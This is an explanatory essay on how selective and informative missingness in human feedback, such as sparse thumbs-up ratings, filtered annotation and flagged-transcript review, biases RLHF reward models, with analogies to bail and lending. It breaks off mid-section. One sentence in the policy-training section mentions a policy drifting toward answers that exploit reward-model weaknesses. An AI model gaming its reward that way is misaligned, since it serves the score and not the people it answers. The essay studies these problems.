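# Learning from Human Feedback That Exists Only Where People Chose to Look

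## How human judgments train a model, and which judgments are missing

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to turn a language model that only continues text into an assistant. People judge some of the model's outputs. Engineers then fit a second model, the reward model, to those judgments so that it can score outputs no person has seen. Finally, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards answers that score well.

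Nobody can read everything a popular chatbot writes, so people judge only a small part of it. Which part they judge can depend on a sampling script, a contractor's guidelines or a user's irritation. This becomes a problem when the judged part differs from the rest. Statisticians and economists have studied the same problem for decades in bail, medicine and lending. A bank, for example, finds out whether an applicant would repay a loan only if it grants the loan.

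### From choices to scores

In most preference data, an annotator, usually a paid worker, sees one prompt with two responses and picks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that this format is used because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

To get from choices to scores, most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response has a hidden score r, and only the gap between two scores matters:

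P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a carpet, and the reward model currently gives response A a score of 1.2 and response B a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the formula predicts that an annotator will pick A with probability 0.69. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice, which is 0.37 if the annotator picks A and 1.17 if the annotator picks B. Training adjusts the scores more when the model gave the actual choice a lower probability. If the annotator picks A, the gap widens by a step proportional to 0.31, and if the annotator picks B, it narrows by a step proportional to 0.69. Over many thousands of pairs, the scores settle at values that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which statisticians call maximum likelihood.

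Adding 10 to both scores would change none of these numbers. In statistics, a quantity is identified if unlimited data of the same kind, together with the stated assumptions, would determine it. Pairwise choices identify the gaps between the scores of responses to the same prompt but not the overall level of those scores, so two terrible answers can have the same gap as two excellent ones.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta fits a Bradley-Terry model to annotators' choices and a classifier to users' reactions to single responses. The classifier estimates the probability p that a given signal, such as a thumbs up, follows a response. Its loss is −log p when the signal occurs and −log(1 − p) when it does not, so every response that drew no thumbs up enters training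 as a zero, whatever the user thought of it.

### From scores to a trained policy

The policy is the model that writes the answers. Training raises its average reward, minus a penalty for straying from a reference version of itself:

average reward − τ × (divergence from the reference model)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities over responses have moved, and τ sets how strongly the penalty discourages that movement. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy may drift towards answers that exploit the reward model's weaknesses. Engineers usually approach the optimum in small steps with algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO).

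At the optimum, each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/τ). With τ at 0.4, the score gap of 0.8 between the two carpet answers multiplies the odds of A against B by e², or about 7.4. An error in a score gap is exponentiated in the same way. If the 0.8 gap came from which answers people happened to judge, training would still multiply the odds of A by 7.4.

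Some teams skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) substitutes the formula for the optimal policy into the Bradley-Terry formula and fits the policy directly to the choices. This removes a training stage but leaves the same gaps in the data, because DPO uses the same choices.

### What the log holds

Four symbols are enough to describe the problem. The example is a chatbot whose users sometimes press thumbs up or thumbs down.

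| Symbol | Meaning | In the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| X | Item: whatever somebody could judge | One answer, with the conversation before it |
| Y* | True label, whether or not anyone recorded it | Whether the answer satisfied the user |
| S | Selection: 1 if a person looked or reacted, 0 if not | Whether the user pressed a thumb |
| Y | Recorded label | Up, down, or a blank that some systems store as zero |

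Suppose the chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 satisfy the user and 200 do not. Satisfied users press thumbs up 2 percent of the time, which makes 16 presses. Annoyed users react more often, pressing thumbs down 10 percent of the time, which makes 20. An engineer who looks only at these 36 reactions finds 44 percent approval, although the true rate is 80 percent. If the engineer instead codes a thumbs up as one and everything else as zero, 784 of the 984 zeros are answers that satisfied the user.

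*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) distinguishes two problems with such data. A missing reaction (Y = 0) does not imply that the user didn't like the answer (Y* = 0), since a user may like an answer without reacting to it. Some answers also prompt reactions more readily than others, so the missing feedback is not spread evenly across answers.

### Where selection enters

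Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are the most visible case of selection, but selection begins before a user sees an answer. Its earliest effects are the hardest to notice. If nobody writes a certain kind of prompt, or no model writes a certain kind of response, no item X exists, and the log does not contain even a blank rating to count.

Prompts come from people who chose to take part. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a public collection of more than 40,000 judged pairs, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia took the coding and multilingual prompts from ShareGPT, a set of conversations that ChatGPT users volunteered before April 2023. They suspect that users kept their requests simple in most languages because models handled those languages badly at the time. Any prompt that a user thought too hard to be worth typing is missing.

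Next, a model has to produce the responses that people compare. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but annotators can express that preference only if they are shown both. The team surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and ran 21 language models on the same everyday prompts. People's values varied widely within every country, but the models' English answers clustered around secular, self-expression values, which matched 41 percent of the human preferences. On average, only 15 percent of four-answer sets included at least one answer on the traditional side. GPT-4o classified the answers and agreed with hand labels 80 to 91 percent of the time, so the exact shares are uncertain, but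 the clustering is too strong to be explained by errors of that size.

Someone must also decide which models' responses are compared. Chatbot Arena is a public site where visitors vote between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that models from OpenAI or Google reached a maximum daily sampling rate of 34 percent on the site, about ten times the maximum for a provider such as the Allen Institute for AI. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models also compete on the site, and they disclose this. The resulting votes provide much more information about a few companies' styles of answering than about everyone else's.

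Annotators see only some of the generated pairs. Nie and colleagues filter pairs by criteria that include the difference in length and in the number of emoji, so that the reward model does not learn that longer answers or answers with more emoji are better. Other teams choose pairs for their statistical value, which is called active learning. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the information in a pair grows with p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that the first response wins. The carpet pair, at 0.69, yields 0.21 out of a possible 0.25. A pair with a score gap of 4 yields less than 0.02, so active learning would seldom select it. This saves money when the predicted gap is right, but if the reward model is confidently wrong about a kind of pair, the people who could correct it will seldom see such pairs.

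Annotators then skip items, and data teams drop more of them afterwards. The guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* required annotators to flag any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice and leave it unrated, whatever the user's intent. A reward model fitted to these data will still score a medical answer, but only by extrapolating from judgments about other things. After annotation, Wang and colleagues removed samples whose three most similar ratings were still far apart, and they left ties out of reward model training.

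Such filters can remove a large share of the data. In MultiPref, a dataset with four judgments per pair, *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators disagreed about the better response on about 39 percent of pairs, even after setting aside cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. *ResponseRank* (2025) ignored ties in the same dataset, 26 percent of the annotations, in both training and evaluation. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) first excluded 151 of 972 judgments for incomplete pairs, failed attention checks and other irregularities, then tested models only on pairs where a participant had called one answer much better. It used only these strong preferences because participants who repeated their judgments three days later picked the same side only 68 percent of the time overall, and slight preferences were less stable. The resulting accuracy measures performance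 on easy cases, but a deployed reward model also has to score close ones.

Once a chatbot is in public use, its users choose which responses to rate. At Google, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, followed 372 developers through about 36,000 turns with an internal coding assistant and found that they gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on roughly 200, or 0.6 percent. An automatic sentiment classifier, run on what developers typed next, marked about 7 percent of turns as negative and 1 percent as positive, so most of the annoyance that developers expressed in writing was never recorded as a rating. People who do give ratings are also selective. *Constraining Participation* (2024) reports a survey of 526 ChatGPT users in which 400 had used the thumbs at some time, but only 23 of those said they did so every time they used ChatGPT. According to *Correcting Selection Bias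 in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), the users who click are mostly those who are very satisfied or very dissatisfied.

The closest published match to the example chatbot is BlenderBot 3, which Meta put on a public website in August 2022. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports that 31 percent of its users gave any feedback. Users reacted to about 107,000 of some 2.7 million bot messages, and 48 percent of those reactions were thumbs up. The team also paid crowdworkers to rate samples of messages with and, unusually, without reactions. Crowdworkers rated 82.5 percent of the messages without a reaction as good. For messages with a reaction, the figure is about 68 percent after weighting the ratings by how often each type of reaction occurred. Of the gap between 48 and 82.5 percent, some 20 points therefore arise because users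 and crowdworkers judged the same messages differently, and about 14 because users reacted to a worse-than-average set of messages.

Finally, reviewers read only some of the transcripts. In Meta's newer system, user reports and uncertain automatic checks are among the triggers for human review of a character. In the BlenderBot study, crowdworkers rated all 2,272 messages that users had flagged as inappropriate, but only 6,207 of the 2.6 million that drew no reaction, about one in 425. If those 6,207 are typical, some 460,000 bad messages drew no reaction, roughly eight times the number that got a thumbs down. A team that read only flagged transcripts would have missed nearly all of them.

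### Why more of the same data does not help

If the example chatbot gives a million answers instead of a thousand, the log holds 36,000 reactions, 16,000 of them thumbs up, and the approval rate is still 44 percent. The standard error falls from about 8 percentage points to about a quarter of a point, so the engineer now has a wrong figure with a narrow interval that makes it look reliable. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make the same distinction when they discuss sustained stress in raters. Independent errors centered on the truth average out as labels accumulate, but a persistent bias in one direction does not. The effect of stress is their hypothesis and has yet to be tested, but the arithmetic holds for any persistent bias, including the one that arises when users react more readily if annoyed. In the BlenderBot log, the selection gap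 is 14 points, while the standard error on the thumbs-up share would be under a fifth of a point if reactions were independent of one another.

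## Selective labels: when a decision determines which outcomes are seen

At a bail hearing, a judge decides whether a defendant goes home or waits in jail for trial. The court later learns whether a released defendant came back, but it never learns whether a jailed defendant would have. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this situation in *The Selective Labels Problem*, which defines data as selectively labeled when the observed outcomes are themselves a consequence of human decision-makers' choices.

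The team wanted to know whether an algorithm could make better release decisions than judges. The obvious test is to compare the algorithm's predictions with what defendants later did, but court records contain that information only for those a judge released. How well these algorithms are tested matters because more than 60 percent of Americans live in jurisdictions that use risk assessment tools before trial (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*). Researchers still disagree about how to handle the missing outcomes. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) uses Pennsylvania court records to compare five approaches for defendants who were denied bail.

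Many other decisions have the same structure. An employer learns how well a candidate performs only after hiring them. For the most part, a child-welfare agency learns whether a child ends up in foster care only if it investigates the call about that child. Doctors confirm a disease only in the patients they test. Medical statisticians have studied the resulting errors as verification bias since at least 1983 (Begg and Greenes, cited in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, 2026).

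In the symbols of the chatbot example, X is now the court file, S is 1 if the judge releases the defendant, and Y* is whether the defendant would return to court if released. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the recorded label as Y = S × Y*. The label is 1 for released defendants who return, and 0 both for released defendants who do not return and for everyone kept in jail. Unless the dataset also stores S, an analyst cannot tell the last two groups apart, just as an engineer cannot tell a dissatisfied user from a silent one when the log codes both as zero.

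### What a model learns from approved loans

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, state that a model fitted to the observed cases estimates P(Y* given X, S = 1), the chance of the outcome among cases with features X that a person selected. The model's user usually wants P(Y* given X), the chance among all cases with features X.

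A hypothetical small lender shows how much the two can differ. Its database records only whether each applicant's income is steady or irregular. The loan officer also meets every applicant, and some of those with irregular incomes bring a signed contract for future work, which the database doesn't record.

| Recorded income | What only the officer saw | Applicants | Would repay | Approved | Approved and repaid |
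|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Nothing relevant to repayment | 1,000 | 750 | 800 | 600 |
| Irregular | A signed contract | 200 | 180 | 160 | 144 |
| Irregular | No contract | 800 | 400 | 40 | 20 |

The lender approved 200 of the 1,000 applicants with irregular incomes, and 164 of those 200 (82 percent) repaid. If it had approved all 1,000, 580 (58 percent) would have repaid. For applicants with steady incomes, the rate is 75 percent in both cases. A model trained on the approved loans therefore ranks applicants with irregular incomes as more likely to repay than those with steady incomes, when they are actually less likely to. If the lender trusts the model and approves everyone with an irregular income, it adds 800 borrowers, of whom only 416 (52 percent) will repay.

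The size of the error follows from a short identity, which holds within any group of items that share the same X:

rate among labeled − rate among all = share unlabeled × (rate among labeled − rate among unlabeled)

For irregular incomes, this gives 0.8 × (0.82 − 0.52) = 0.24, the gap between 82 and 58 percent. The error disappears if every item has a label or if the labeled and unlabeled items have the same rate. It can be large when most items lack labels, as in chatbot logs.

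Engineers cannot catch this bad model in the usual way, by testing it on data they held back from training, because the officer approved the held-back loans too. About 82 percent of the held-back loans to people with irregular incomes were therefore repaid, and the model passes the test.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem as a graduate student while consulting for a microlending company. If the model would have refused a loan that the loan officers had approved, D'Amour could check its decision against whether the borrower repaid. But there was no repayment data for applicants the officers had refused, so D'Amour couldn't check the model's decisions to approve them. These were the cases the company most needed to check, because it was exploring whether machine learning could expand its lending.

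Lenders occasionally accept the cost of lending to people they would normally reject, to see whether they repay. Kreditech, a German lender whose data appear in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019), accepted 39,579 applications and rejected 18,047. It also granted 1,967 loans without scoring the applicants. Those borrowers defaulted 1.7 times as often as the accepted applicants. If they were typical of everyone who applied, the rejected applicants would have defaulted about 3.2 times as often as the accepted ones.

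### What the officer saw and the database lacks

The signed contract is what Lakkaraju and colleagues call an unobservable, something the human decision-maker knew but the dataset does not contain. Suppose instead that the officer never saw any contracts and approved 20 percent of applicants with irregular incomes at random. The lender would again make 200 such loans, but 116 borrowers (58 percent) would repay, and the model would be right about both income groups.

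The approved loans would still overstate the overall repayment rate. Of approved borrowers, 71.6 percent would repay, compared with 66.5 percent of all applicants, because the officer approves applicants with steady incomes more often. An analyst can correct that average, since the database records each applicant's type of income. Statisticians call such labels missing at random. The original example is harder because the contract affected both approval and repayment but was not recorded. If the database had also recorded the contract, the model could have learned the correct rates, 90 and 50 percent, from the same approved loans.

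Kreditech's figures illustrate the difference. The scorecard that normally rejects applicants there uses recorded features, so the higher default rate in the unscored sample could come entirely from applicants whose files looked worse. The higher rate shows that accepted borrowers differ from applicants in general, but it is weak evidence that unrecorded factors played a part.

Human decision-makers usually have more information than a scorecard uses. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied data from the child maltreatment hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which contain over 800 variables for each of 83,311 referrals. A call worker may still react to something the caller described that none of those variables captures. In the heart attack setting of *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, a model uses an electrocardiogram, while the doctor who decides whether to order further tests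 also has other clinical information. The confirmed diagnoses therefore come from patients whom a doctor chose to test for reasons that the electrocardiogram may not show.

An unobserved factor can make the selected cases look worse as well as better. An officer who approved relatives with poor prospects, for example, would make a group look worse than it is. Determining the direction of the bias requires the missing outcomes, so the data alone are not enough. Lakkaraju and colleagues partly get around this problem with a method called contraction, which uses the fact that some judges release more defendants than others.

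Chatbot feedback also depends on unobservables. A programmer who asks for a function knows whether it ran in her project, and a pharmacist who asks about a dosage may recognize a mistake that most readers would miss. This knowledge affects whether and how they react, but the log contains only the text of the conversation.

### Noise, shift and bandit feedback

Selective labels are easy to confuse with label noise, in which people look at the right items but record some wrong answers. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped increasing shares of the labels in preference data and found that the reward model's margins between responses shrank towards zero, as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. If annotators prefer carpet answer A with probability 0.69 and a random fifth of the labels are swapped, the recorded preference falls to 0.61 and the fitted score gap falls from 0.8 to about 0.46. Answer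 A would still score higher until half the labels were swapped.

Every label in the lending table is correct, yet the model ranks the two groups in the wrong order because it has no outcomes for applicants who never received a loan. The usual check for noise, asking a second person to judge the same items, would not reveal this problem.

Distribution shift is another related problem. In its most common form, covariate shift, the mix of cases changes between training and use, but the relationship between X and Y* stays the same. A hospital might use a model trained mostly on younger patients to assess older ones. Selective labels can distort the observed relationship even when the population stays the same. Ulichney and Coston (2026) point out in *Beyond the Training Distribution* that hidden labels can make P(Y* given X) appear to have changed. The invented lender would see repayment among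 irregular earners fall from 82 to 58 percent once it approved all of them. It might conclude that the economy had worsened or that a new kind of borrower had arrived, although the applicants were the same people as before.

The two problems often occur together, and Ulichney and Coston built an estimator for that case. It assumes that selection depends only on recorded features, which they note cannot be tested directly with the observed data.

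The problem most closely related to selective labels is bandit feedback, in which a decision-maker also sees only the outcome of the action taken. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", where a gambler who pulls one lever sees what that machine pays but learns nothing about the others. Similarly, a news site that shows a visitor one of five headlines learns only how the visitor responds to that one. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) identifies a difference between the two problems: the news site observes an outcome whichever headline it shows, but a lender observes nothing when it rejects an applicant.

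Wei analyzes this problem for a lender that starts without knowing the repayment rate and cannot tell its applicants apart. Each loan earns 1 − c if the borrower repays and loses c if not, so lending is profitable on average when the repayment rate is above c. If the lender discounts future profits, its best rule is to lend until its estimate of the repayment rate falls below a threshold, then stop permanently. After it stops, it sees no new outcomes that could correct the estimate, so an unlucky run of defaults can end lending to people who would have repaid. If the lender cares only about its average profit over an unlimited future, the best rule always gives every applicant some chance of a loan.

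Computer scientists who study online learning call a similar setting apple tasting, since the only way to find out whether an apple is good is to bite it. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) studies a learner that sees the correct label only when it predicts a one. The paper proves that this learner can still learn, without randomizing, any class of rules that is learnable in the easiest standard online setting, where it sees every label. The result depends on the learner choosing which labels it sees, which isn't possible when an engineer trains a reward model on last year's log, because other people already made those choices.

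### Does human feedback fit the pattern?

In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) argue that selective labels and confounding do not arise when the outcome is independent of the decision, and a footnote puts labels assigned by human annotators in this group. Their general causal diagram for models that support human decisions contains recorded features, unobservables, a decision, the true outcome Y* and the recorded proxy Y. In bail and lending, an arrow runs from the decision to the outcome, so they call the outcome decision-dependent. For decision-independent tasks, which have no such arrow, they argue that the main worry is measurement error, such as a toxicity rating that misses what people mean by toxic.

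Their framework leaves out generative models and reinforcement learning, so applying it to reward models is an extension they did not make. The extended argument would run as follows:

1. The decision to look at an answer does not change how good the answer is.
2. If a decision does not change the true label, it cannot cause a selective labels problem.
3. Reward models learn from human judgments of answers, so their training data may contain wrong labels but not selectively missing ones.

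The first premise is mostly right. An answer that gives the wrong date for a battle is wrong whether or not anyone reads it.

The second premise is false, as medicine shows. Whether a patient has a tumor does not depend on the decision to do a biopsy, yet estimates of diagnostic accuracy go wrong when doctors confirm the disease only in patients they selected. With bail, it is harder to separate affecting an outcome from allowing it to be observed, because release does both. It gives the defendant the opportunity to return or disappear, and it lets the court record which happened. Selective labels require only the second effect. Guerdan and colleagues come close to saying this when they concede that selection bias can cause trouble wherever people collect data non-randomly.

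Whether the conclusion holds therefore depends on how the dataset was produced. It holds for a fixed batch in which annotators judge every item. If a team draws 5,000 pairs and has people label all of them, the unlabeled share in the identity above is zero, and so is the error from selection within the batch. Annotators who compare two responses see both, so there is no unchosen action with an unknown result. They also read much the same text as the reward model does, which leaves less room for unobservables. The team still has to worry about label noise from careless annotators and about whether its 5,000 pairs resemble what users will ask. Any mismatch is ordinary covariate shift if people judge similar text in the same way.

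Annotators rarely label every item in a batch. *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention* (Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan, 2026) studies annotators who may decline to answer, and tests its method on labels for consumer complaints. Suppose annotators label 97 percent of the easy items in a batch and 83 percent of the hard ones. If the batch is half easy and half hard, hard items make up 46 percent of the recorded labels instead of 50. This distortion is modest, and an engineer who knows which items are hard can correct for it by reweighting. A rule that excludes a whole topic does more damage, because reweighting cannot recover judgments that nobody made. For example, annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference* had to leave medical and legal requests unrated.

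Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) later addressed this problem directly in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*. They give each human rating of an AI output an indicator for whether the rater completed it, which plays the same role as S. Raters may opt out of sensitive content, abandon the task halfway or fail an attention check. In their simulations, methods that assumed ratings go missing completely at random produced confidence intervals that missed the true value far too often. This does not contradict the 2023 footnote, because a rater who refuses to read a disturbing answer leaves its rating missing without changing how safe the answer is.

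Review of flagged transcripts is more like the child-welfare hotline than a fixed batch. A moderator reads a conversation because a user reported it or an automatic check fired. If most reports about dosage answers come from pharmacists who spotted a mistake, flagged dosage answers will be wrong far more often than dosage answers in general. A classifier trained on the moderators' verdicts will then overestimate the danger of the whole topic. On topics where users believe a confident error and report nothing, the classifier will have no verdicts to learn from. Missing labels are easier to get here than in bail, because a company can pay someone to read an unflagged transcript later, whereas no court can find out what a jailed defendant would have done.

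Bail is a closer match when the outcome depends on releasing an answer. Suppose a coding assistant drafts four versions of a function and shows the user only the one its reward model scores highest. Showing that version has an outcome, such as whether it saves the user an hour of work. The other three have no such outcome, so this is bandit feedback. If a safety filter blocks all four and the user gets a refusal, the company, like a lender after a rejection, learns nothing about how any of them would have served the user. These outcomes would count as decision-dependent even in the 2023 diagram.

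One advantage of selection by a model over selection by a judge is that, as D'Amour notes, engineers usually know exactly which inputs an automated system received, so they do not have to guess what else it took into account. But if the assistant always shows the top-scored draft, no one finds out whether a low-scored draft would have worked.

Voluntary reactions differ most from the fixed batch, and they are worse than bail in one respect, because a user deciding whether to press thumbs down already knows whether the answer was satisfying. A judge has to guess whether a defendant will return, and a loan officer whether an applicant will repay. In the example chatbot, annoyed users press a thumb five times as often as satisfied ones, so the true label itself affects whether anyone records it. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* models this dependence with separate response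 rates for satisfied and dissatisfied users. Hired annotators can later judge the conversations that got no reaction, but they supply their own opinion, and in the BlenderBot data crowdworkers and users often disagreed about the same messages. There is also no obvious equivalent of the missing column for contracts. Unless the recorded text settles whether the user was satisfied, two users can have identical conversations but feel differently about them, and that difference can determine whether they react.

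## Informative missingness: when silence depends on the answer

A rating can be missing because nobody asked for it, because people who use the chatbot for a particular purpose rarely leave ratings, or because satisfied users have nothing to complain about. Only the last case is what statisticians call informative missingness, where the chance that a rating is missing depends on what the rating would have been. An engineer needs to know which case applies, because a correction that works for one can leave most of the error in place for another.

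### Rubin's three cases

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst can ignore the process that causes data to go missing, and statisticians still use a classification that grew out of this work. To apply it to the example chatbot, suppose that half of the 1,000 answers are about coding. Users are satisfied with 70 percent of the coding answers and 90 percent of the others, so the overall rate is still 80 percent.

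Labels are missing completely at random if every item has the same chance of getting one. This would hold if the app picked one answer in 50 at random and every user it asked gave a rating. The share of thumbs up would then be accurate, apart from sampling error.

Labels are missing at random if the chance of a label depends only on what the log records:

P(S = 1 given X, Y*) = P(S = 1 given X)

Suppose users rate 6 percent of coding answers and 2 percent of other answers, whether or not they are satisfied. Coding then supplies 30 of the 40 ratings, and the share of thumbs up falls to 75 percent. The engineer can correct this by computing the share within each topic and averaging the two shares, weighted by the number of answers in each topic.

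Labels are missing not at random if satisfaction still affects the chance of a label after the analyst accounts for everything in the log. That is the original example, in which 2 percent of satisfied users and 10 percent of dissatisfied users react. Averaging by topic now removes very little of the error:

| Labels are missing | Who reacts | Share of thumbs up | After averaging by topic |
|---|---|---|---|
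| Completely at random | 2% of everyone | 80% | 80% |
| At random | 6% on coding, 2% on other subjects | 75% | 80% |
| Not at random | 2% of satisfied users, 10% of dissatisfied users | 44% | 48% |

Rubin showed that a Bayesian or likelihood-based analysis can ignore how labels went missing if they are missing at random and the parameters of the missing-data process are distinct from the ones the analyst wants to estimate. Distinct means that knowing one set of parameters does not restrict the other. The model must still include the topic, or it will reproduce the 75 percent. A plain average with a standard error also requires that the recorded values not affect the chance that a label is missing.

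These terms are not fully settled. *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (2013) points out that Rubin's paper did not mention "missing completely at random" and defined "missing at random" only for the gaps that actually occurred. Several later authors cite Rubin's paper for a stronger condition, which covers every pattern of gaps that could have occurred. The equation above states the stronger condition.

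### Many satisfaction rates fit the same counts

Informative missingness can cause large errors. Suppose 83 percent of a chatbot's answers satisfy users, and dissatisfied users are about 9.5 times as likely to react as satisfied ones. If 1 percent of satisfied users react, then out of 10,000 answers, 83 get a thumbs up and about 161 get a thumbs down, so only 34 percent of the reactions are positive.

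*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, by Andrea Morandi and Mahesh Viswanathan of Cisco, is the source of the two percentages. It mentions a deployed system with a "naive" quality of 34 percent and a "recovered" true quality of 83 percent. The example comes from an earlier disclosure, *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization* (Gupta and Morandi, 2025), so it rests on the developers' own account. The word "recovered" also suggests that 83 percent is the output of a correction, not a count of satisfied users. The ratio of 9.5 follows from the two percentages if unequal reaction rates are the only cause of the gap.

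An engineer who sees only the 34 percent cannot work backwards to the 83. Let q be the share of answers that satisfy users, r₊ the reaction rate of satisfied users and r₋ the reaction rate of dissatisfied users. If everyone who reacts presses the button they mean, the log contains two quantities:

thumbs up per answer = q × r₊

thumbs down per answer = (1 − q) × r₋

These are two equations with three unknowns. In the example chatbot, there are 16 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down per 1,000 answers, and every row of this table produces exactly those counts:

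| Satisfied users (q) | Satisfied users who react (r₊) | Dissatisfied users who react (r₋) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 2.5% |
| 44.4% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| 80% | 2% | 10% |
| 95% | 1.7% | 40% |

The same construction works for any satisfaction rate q between 1.6 and 98 percent. Dividing the thumbs up per answer by q gives r₊, and dividing the thumbs down per answer by 1 − q gives r₋. Both are valid probabilities, and together they reproduce the counts. The satisfaction rate is therefore not identified, and a million more answers would measure the two counts more precisely but would not show which row is correct.

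The labels are missing at random in the row with 44.4 percent, where everyone reacts at the same rate, but not in the row with 80 percent. Both rows fit the log equally well, yet 44 percent of the 964 users who stayed silent are satisfied under the first and 81 percent under the second. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues, in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, proved that for any model in which data are missing not at random, there is one in which they are missing at random and which fits the observed data exactly as well. No test on the log alone can therefore determine which kind of missingness produced it.

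Splitting the log by topic helps if the engineer assumes that r₊ and r₋ are the same for every topic. Without a further assumption, each new topic adds two counts and three unknowns. In the example, coding answers get 7 thumbs up and 15 thumbs down, and the others get 9 and 5. With r₊ and r₋ shared, these four counts determine the four unknowns and give the correct satisfaction rates, 70 percent for coding answers and 90 percent for the others.

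But suppose dissatisfied users outside coding actually react 20 percent of the time, so that the other answers get 10 thumbs down instead of 5. The same calculation fits all four counts perfectly, but it gives an overall satisfaction rate of 62 percent when the true rate is 80 percent. The engineer could not tell from the log that the assumption was false.

### A simulation in which the truth is known

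Morandi and Viswanathan tested several corrections on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 64,000 prompts. Each prompt has four answers, and GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 10. They sampled 5,000 prompts, with 20,000 answers, and counted an answer as satisfactory if it scored at least 7, which 62.5 percent did. They then used clustering software to sort the prompts into 18 topics and dropped the 49 percent of answers that fitted none of them.

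They then hid the scores and simulated users. In each topic, satisfied users reacted at a rate drawn between 2 and 12 percent. Dissatisfied users reacted at that rate multiplied by a factor drawn between 1 and a maximum, which the team set to 1, 3, 10 or 30. The draw favored small factors, so at a maximum of 10 the typical factor was about 3. Simulated users who reacted always gave their true opinion.

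Most of the corrections are Bayesian, meaning they combine the data with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the analyst believes beforehand. The prior usually matters less as data accumulate, but when many combinations of values fit the data equally well, the choice among them depends on the prior no matter how much data there is. The table gives each method's error in percentage points.

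| Method | Up to 1:1 | Up to 3:1 | Up to 10:1 | Up to 30:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw share of thumbs up | 2.5 | 18.0 | 36.3 | 43.0 |
| Weights based on each topic's reaction rate | 0.2 | 11.8 | 24.6 | 31.2 |
| Bayesian, satisfied and dissatisfied users react equally | 0.8 | 13.0 | 26.1 | 32.8 |
| Bayesian, same r₊ and r₋ in every topic | 9.8 | 26.7 | 22.2 | 16.4 |
| Bayesian, no topics | 8.8 | 16.6 | 25.1 | 31.4 |
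| Bayesian, separate rates per topic, weak priors | 10.9 | 24.1 | 33.0 | 35.9 |
| Bayesian, separate rates per topic, informed priors | 12.5 | 4.4 | 7.7 | 12.9 |

The paper's abstract gives the raw share's error as 25 to 43 points across the sweep, but the results show 2.5 points at 1:1, so the 25 is probably a typo for 2.5. The abstract also says that every method with weak priors misses by 22 to 33 points, which is true only at 10:1.

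The informed priors put r₊ at around 7 percent and the ratio of r₋ to r₊ at around 2.5, both with a fairly wide spread. With these priors, the error stays between 4 and 13 points. This is a large improvement when dissatisfied users react much more readily, but when the ratio is 1:1, the informed model does worse than the raw share because it corrects for a difference in reaction rates that doesn't exist.

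Even the successful estimates are imprecise. At 10:1, the informed model estimates 55 percent satisfaction, with a 95 percent interval from 38 to 72. When the team repeated the simulation 50 times, the interval contained the true value every time, but its median width was 40 points. The model in which everyone reacts equally gave intervals only about 6 points wide, and none of the 50 contained the true value. Yet the two models predicted held-out counts almost equally well, and analysts often choose between models on that basis. The authors note that a model can fit the feedback well and still be far wrong about satisfaction.

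GPT-4's scores define both the truth and the simulated reactions, so the comparison between methods is fair even if GPT-4 is a poor judge. The scores are a weaker guide to what real users would think. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected complaints that users had typed in real conversations and asked models to revise the criticized answers with and without the complaint. When only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, a strong judge model preferred that revision 34 percent of the time if a large model had written both versions and 54 percent if a small one had. These rates are rough because a model also decided which revisions had fixed the problem, and its verdicts on the real conversations agreed only weakly with those of human annotators. Agreement was good on errors the team had planted,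 but the judge still failed to prefer the large model's corrected answer 45 percent of the time.

### Can the priors come from a dashboard?

Morandi and Viswanathan say that operators can set the informed priors without any labels, using counts that every feedback dashboard shows. They also say that the priors describe only how users behave and do not constrain the model's estimates of quality. If both claims were right, this would solve the problem with little effort.

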